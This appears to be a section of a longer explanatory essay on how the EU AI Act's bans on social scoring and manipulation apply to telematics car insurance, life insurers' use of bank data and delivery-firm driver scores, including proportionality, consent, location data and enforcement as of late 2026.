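According to the European Commission, a car insurer with a telematics-based tariff may raise a driver's premium for speeding or other unsafe driving, provided the increase is proportionate to the risky behaviour. By contrast, the Commission regards it as banned social scoring when a life insurer obtains people's spending data from a bank and an AI system uses the data to refuse them cover or charge them more.

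Both insurers use behaviour to price a policy, but the car insurer's data come from the activity it insures. Most people would expect a car insurer to care how they drive, but they don't expect a life insurer to see what they bought last month.

Data aren't relevant just because they predict claims well. If a life insurer found that people who spend more than $100 a month on alcohol die earlier, an actuary could argue that this is as relevant to life insurance as speeding is to car insurance. The Commission's example doesn't settle the case, because the Commission assumes that the bank data in it are unrelated. But the ban refers to the context in which the data arose, so an insurer that asks applicants how much they drink is less likely to break it than one that looks this up in their bank records.

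Insurers want this kind of data. *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation* (van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes, 2024) reports that one British insurer used machine learning to pre-approve people for life insurance from their bank and credit data, and that Dutch insurers expected to use bank data too. The ban now restricts the Dutch insurers, but not a British insurer that sells only in the UK.

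The hidden-sale programme does surprisingly well on relevance, because the carmaker sells driving data to companies that insure driving. It would probably still be illegal in the EU, where data protection law restricts companies from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. In an inspection, a company also has to show that it collected the data lawfully.

The same law also covers the firms that make the scores. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, in which the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. A data firm that scored European drivers for insurers couldn't defend itself by saying it had only supplied a number if the insurers relied heavily on its scores. In a later case, the court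 held that people have a right to meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind an automated decision about them.

### Proportionate to risk or to fault?

The Commission doesn't explain how to tell whether an increase is proportionate. An authority could compare it with the risk a driver poses or with what she did wrong. For speeding the two mostly agree, but in other cases they come apart:

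| What lowers the score | Proportionate to risk | Proportionate to fault |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding | Higher premium | Higher premium |
| Braking hard when a van cuts in | Higher premium, if such stops predict crashes | No increase |
| Driving home from night shifts | Higher premium | No increase |
| Living in a busy city | Higher premium | No increase |

The act mentions the "gravity" of the behaviour, which suggests fault. The telematics example is about risk, but specifically the higher risk of an accident "caused by that driving behaviour". Taken literally, this would stop an insurer from charging for hard braking where it is only a sign of something else. In Tesla's formula, a hard-braking measure of 1 raises predicted collisions by 26%, which adds $260 to a $1,000 premium if the premium rises in proportion. If half of the link is causal, $130 is for risk that the braking causes and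 $130 is for things like following too closely, which an insurer could measure if it wants to charge for them.

A court may not read one example so closely, especially since the guidelines don't bind it. The Commission accepts that risk scoring is an essential part of insurance, so risk will probably count for more than fault when an insurer sets a price. The case for considering fault is stronger when an employer takes away shifts, because that punishes the driver rather than covering the cost of her crashes.

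### Things a driver can't control

If a driver loses a dollar or two for braking hard when a van cuts in, few people would call that disproportionate, and such bad luck tends to even out over many trips.

Hard brakes forced by other road users don't even out if one driver faces worse traffic than others. Suppose two drivers each cause four hard brakes per 100 miles by their own inattention. Other road users force two more on the suburban driver and six more on the city driver, so their rates are 6 and 10. An insurer could compare each of them with drivers on similar roads, or charge the city driver openly for the risk of city traffic. Either would be easier to defend than a score that rates the city driver as the worse driver of the two.

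The night-shift nurse is a harder case because driving while tired does cause crashes. In Tesla's formula, ten points on the late-night measure raise predicted collisions by 34%, and ten points on excessive speeding raise them by 48%. If an insurer raised premiums in proportion to predicted collisions, the nurse's commute could add about 70% as much to a premium as another driver's illegal speeding.

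Van Bekkum and colleagues distinguish discrimination in the legal sense from other unfair ways of treating customers differently. They look at four of these: premiums that people can't influence, premiums based on characteristics that seem irrelevant, premiums that reinforce financial inequality, and premiums that shut people out of insurance. The nurse has little influence over when she drives, and if night workers earn less than average, charging them more reinforces inequality.

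Discrimination law probably wouldn't help her, because it protects people on grounds such as ethnicity, religion and age, and working nights isn't one of them. She might have a case if the higher prices fell mainly on an ethnic minority. The European Commission says that the ban on social scoring can cover unfair treatment beyond those grounds, so in principle it could help her more. But an insurer could probably defend the extra charge by showing that her risk is higher and the charge matches it.

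A rule against basing prices on anything people can't control would also rule out age. Van Bekkum and colleagues give the example of two drivers with light cars, one of whom pays more because he is older. But lawmakers sometimes forbid accurate predictors. EU insurers have not been allowed to charge men and women different premiums since 2012, although sex helps to predict claims. Lawmakers could protect shift workers too, if they were willing to have other customers pay for it.

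### Location

An app needs a car's location to look up the speed limit, which is clearly a relevant use. But anyone with the same records can also see visits to a clinic, a mosque or a lover. Suppose an insurer found that cars parked outside bars until midnight crash more often. The link to driving would be real, but an insurer that scored drivers on it would be judging how they spend their evenings. The European Commission objects to scoring that leads to generalised surveillance, so this would be much riskier for the insurer than charging for speed. The insurer could avoid most of the problem by having the phone compare the speed with the limit and send only the result.

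### When a discount costs other people money

The ban can cover rewards as well as penalties, because rewarding some people means treating others less favourably. An insurer that charges drivers $150 more for refusing to be scored therefore gains little by calling the difference a discount for those who accept. But the European Commission does not object to an online shop giving faster refunds to customers who return few goods, partly because everyone else still gets the standard process. The insurance equivalent would be letting drivers who refuse scoring buy the old policy at the old price.

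In the earlier example, a safe driver refused scoring and her premium rose from $800 to $880 because other safe drivers had left her group. It isn't clear that the ban protects her. Nobody has scored her, and the insurer can show that drivers in her group cost it an average of $880 each. If the insurer charged her $980, an authority would have a better case against it, because neither her driving nor her group's costs would explain the last $100. The ban might therefore stop an insurer from punishing people who refuse, but it wouldn't stop the unravelling that raised her premium to $880.

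### Where the law and the philosophers disagree

The EU's ban on manipulative AI doesn't cover a good deal of the manipulation that philosophers object to. Susser and colleagues think that manipulation damages how people decide, even when they benefit from it. The European Commission also says that the ban exists to protect autonomy, but the ban requires actual or likely significant harm, so a driver whom software manipulates into driving more safely has no complaint under it. She may have a complaint under EU consumer law, which forbids misleading commercial practices and doesn't require significant harm. The alert that suggests she is about to lose $150 could break that law.

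Neither ban covers most cases of value capture. A driver who turns down a friend at midnight to protect a score of 95 has lost something, but few authorities would call that loss significant harm. The law comes closest to addressing value capture in its concern with designs meant to be addictive. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concludes that the bans already cover the most harmful of these designs and that the rest need monitoring.

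The law also forbids some deals that several philosophical views would allow. For example, a life insurer might openly offer $200 off to customers who share their bank records, explain exactly how it will use them, and leave the ordinary price unchanged. Economists would call this a fair exchange, and Noggle and Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation, because nothing about it is hidden or misleading. But the ban on social scoring has no exception for consent, so the offer could still be illegal if the bank data count as unrelated to life insurance. Grant's view fits the law better, because she objects to people using power outside the area where it is legitimate.

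The ban makes some people worse off, such as a careful spender who would have liked the $200. The best argument for it is that when some customers consent, it affects those who don't. Once most low-risk customers share their bank records, an insurer has reason to suspect anyone who refuses, just as it does with driving scores. The law spares people the choice between sharing their records and being suspected by keeping bank records out of insurance altogether.

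A delivery firm could announce that any driver who brakes hard once will lose a week's shifts. Losing a week's pay for one hard stop seems disproportionate under the AI Act, even if the drivers had agreed to the rule. The rule is not hidden or misleading, and an economist might accept it if drivers could easily find other work.

### Enforcement and amendments

Authorities have hardly begun to enforce the bans. Member states had until August 2025 to name the responsible authorities, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had a contact point on the EU's list. The Future of Privacy Forum knew of no action under the social-scoring ban when it reviewed the rules, and no authority appears to have applied either ban to a driving score by early December 2026. According to the forum, enforcement became possible in August 2025, but the European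 Commission gives the date as August 2026.

In the Commission's consultation, most member states saw no need to change the list of bans, mainly because they had little experience of using it. Lawmakers added to the list anyway in July 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the additions cover AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and that they took effect on 2 December. The bans on manipulation and social scoring did not change.

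The act also lists high-risk uses, which are legal but come with duties such as risk management and human oversight. The same July amendment delayed most of these duties until December 2027. The list includes software that manages workers, so it should cover the delivery firm's score. It also includes pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance. Some respondents to the European Commission's consultation objected to this omission, and the Commission has promised to watch for harm there. Until the list changes, a car insurer that scores its customers will have fewer duties under the act than a delivery firm that scores its drivers.
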